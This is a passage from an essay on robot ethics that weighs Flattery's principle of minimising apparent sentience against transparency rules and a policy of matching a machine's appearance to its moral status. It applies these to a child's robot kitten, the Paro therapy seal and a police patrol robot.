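3. Society can either make such robots and then restrict how people treat them, or avoid making them as far as possible.
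4. Avoiding them would reduce the danger more effectively, and would not require a new and divisive kind of law.
5. So designers should minimise the appearance of sentience in robots, unless they have a stronger moral reason not to.

This result is awkward for people who defend robot rights with the indirect argument, because it gives them a reason to oppose making the robots they want to protect. Flattery's principle is about appearances that make people react whether they want to or not. He does not expect designers to prevent all attachment. Many people kept rocks as pets in the 1970s, and no designer could have stopped them.

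The principle can't be more certain than the claim that mistreating such robots makes people worse. Step 4 also covers only the danger. If gentle play with a robot kitten can make a child gentler, a company that stops making the kitten removes that benefit along with the risk.

The principle is probably also too broad. On Flattery's account, people harm themselves by suppressing their pity, and they pity a robot when it seems to be in distress. A robot that purrs when stroked may seem sentient, but the purring doesn't make people pity it. Designers could therefore remove only the signs of distress, such as yelping.

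Removing the yelp might lead people to hit the robot more often. Wieringa found that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that can simulate distress, so the yelp may be what stops some of them. Each blow to a silent robot would do less to wear down people's sympathy, so removing the yelp would still be worthwhile if Flattery is right that the harm happens this way. But if the harm comes from getting used to lashing out, more frequent hitting would make it worse.

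### Transparency and matching appearances

Under the fourth of the British principles of robotics, designers should not make robots "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Researchers from technology, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted the principles in 2010. A British Standard on the ethical design of robots incorporated them in 2016, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of robotics* (2017).

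The group had robot pets in mind. It welcomed them as a comfort for people who can't look after an animal, but worried that a manufacturer might tell an attached owner that her pet had needs and charge her for meeting them. To prevent this, the group said that anyone who owns or deals with a robot should be able to find out what it really is, perhaps through a bar code or a public database. It found this principle the hardest of its five to put into words.

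A robot dog with a see-through panel showing its circuits would satisfy the British principle but not Flattery's. The British principle is meant to prevent false beliefs, while Flattery's concerns reactions that people have even when their beliefs are true. Cynthia Breazeal, who developed an expressive robot called Kismet at MIT, knew how it worked as well as anyone could. According to Darling, she still felt "a sharp sense of loss" when she finished her doctorate and had to leave it. *Robot transparency, trust and utility* asserts that a robot can be both transparent and emotionally engaging. If so, companies could sell honest robot pets that still engage people emotionally, but transparency would not remove the reactions Flattery worries about. It would also make no difference to the man hitting the robot dog, because he already knows it is a machine.

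Another proposal is that a machine's appearance should match its moral status. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza call the British principle "one half" of this policy in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). The principle deals with machines that seem to matter more than they do, but machines could also seem to matter less than they do. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a machine with a mind like a human's in a dull box. It desperately wants to live, but it can only display a message asking the user to confirm the deletion of its program.

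Designers who followed Flattery's principle mechanically could build that box. He assumes that robots feel nothing, and if that stopped being true, making them look unfeeling would hide their suffering. The matching policy avoids this problem because under it, a robot dog that could suffer would have to show it.

The matching policy also permits more affection from owners. Schwitzgebel and Sebo do not mind if someone mourns an AI companion as she might a character in a film, provided her ordinary attitudes return afterwards. They object to designs that lead people to make bad sacrifices, such as a parent who pays for a chatbot's luxury features when the children need emergency dental care. They mention Darling's worry about callousness as another possible reason against overly lifelike designs, but say it needs more research.

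*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of humanlike AI, points out that designers can match a machine's appearance to its moral status only if they know roughly what that status is. This is hardly a difficulty for a Moflin. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest not building machines whose status experts seriously dispute, and making only ones that clearly matter morally or clearly don't. The overview treats this as an ideal and warns that there may be no clean way to get from one kind to the other.

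### A child's pet, a therapy seal and a patrol robot

The best option depends a good deal on what the robot is for. For a robot kitten that belongs to a four-year-old, a law would be almost useless, since nobody would prosecute the child and her parents can take the kitten away. The kitten's design matters much more, and one that goes limp when she squeezes it is probably better for her than one that squeals.

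Schwitzgebel and Garza think a partial exception might be justified for toys that seem more sentient than they are, if the toys help children develop moral feelings and the children later understand that the toys don't seriously matter. Transparency is less useful to a child, who can't look up her robot kitten in a database, but her parents can do it for her. The British principle would also protect the family from a company that told the child her kitten would starve without a paid upgrade.

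Paro is the clearest example of what people could lose if designers made robots look less alive. Any good it does depends on its seeming like a small animal, and Darling reports that most patients who work with it treat it as if it were alive. If Paro were a plain box with the same sensors, hardly anyone would pity it, but nobody would want to stroke it.

Flattery accepts that health care can be a good enough reason to make a robot seem sentient. The danger is also smaller with Paro than with many robots, because patients mostly stroke it and staff are usually nearby. Paro's makers could reconsider having it imitate anger when someone hits it, but that reaction might be useful if it gets a confused patient to be gentler.

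Transparency is harder with Paro, because some patients with dementia can't understand that it is a machine, even when told repeatedly. The British principle does not clearly forbid giving it to them, since it is mainly meant to prevent exploitation, and calming a patient doesn't exploit him. Relatives and staff should still be able to find out what the seal does and why the home uses it. A new law to protect the seal would add little, because the seal belongs to the home and visitors already aren't allowed to damage it.

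A four-legged patrol robot has much less reason to look alive. It may need legs to climb stairs, but it doesn't need a face or a whimper. Its makers already see no point in making it cute, so they would give up almost nothing by following Flattery's principle.

Mamak's ban would be more troubling here than in the other two cases. If a doglike police robot counted as life-like, someone who kicked it at a protest could be fined even if the robot was undamaged. In *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (Monash Lens, 2023), Sparrow discusses a young woman who kicked a four-legged robot in the head. He suggests that as robots increasingly spy on people and police them, some hostility towards them may be a sign of a healthy democracy. The article ends by saying that thinking about character might even be a reason to give military and police robots in public streets "the boot".

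A protester who kicks a patrol robot because she objects to surveillance does not necessarily enjoy the thought of anything suffering. Mamak's law would still treat her the same as a bully who kicks it to see it stagger, because both kicks are deliberate and both may upset onlookers. If she breaks the robot, its owner can already use property law against her. Boden and colleagues considered letting owners equip robots to defend themselves, but decided against it because they did not think a robot should ever carry a weapon, such as a taser, for its own protection.
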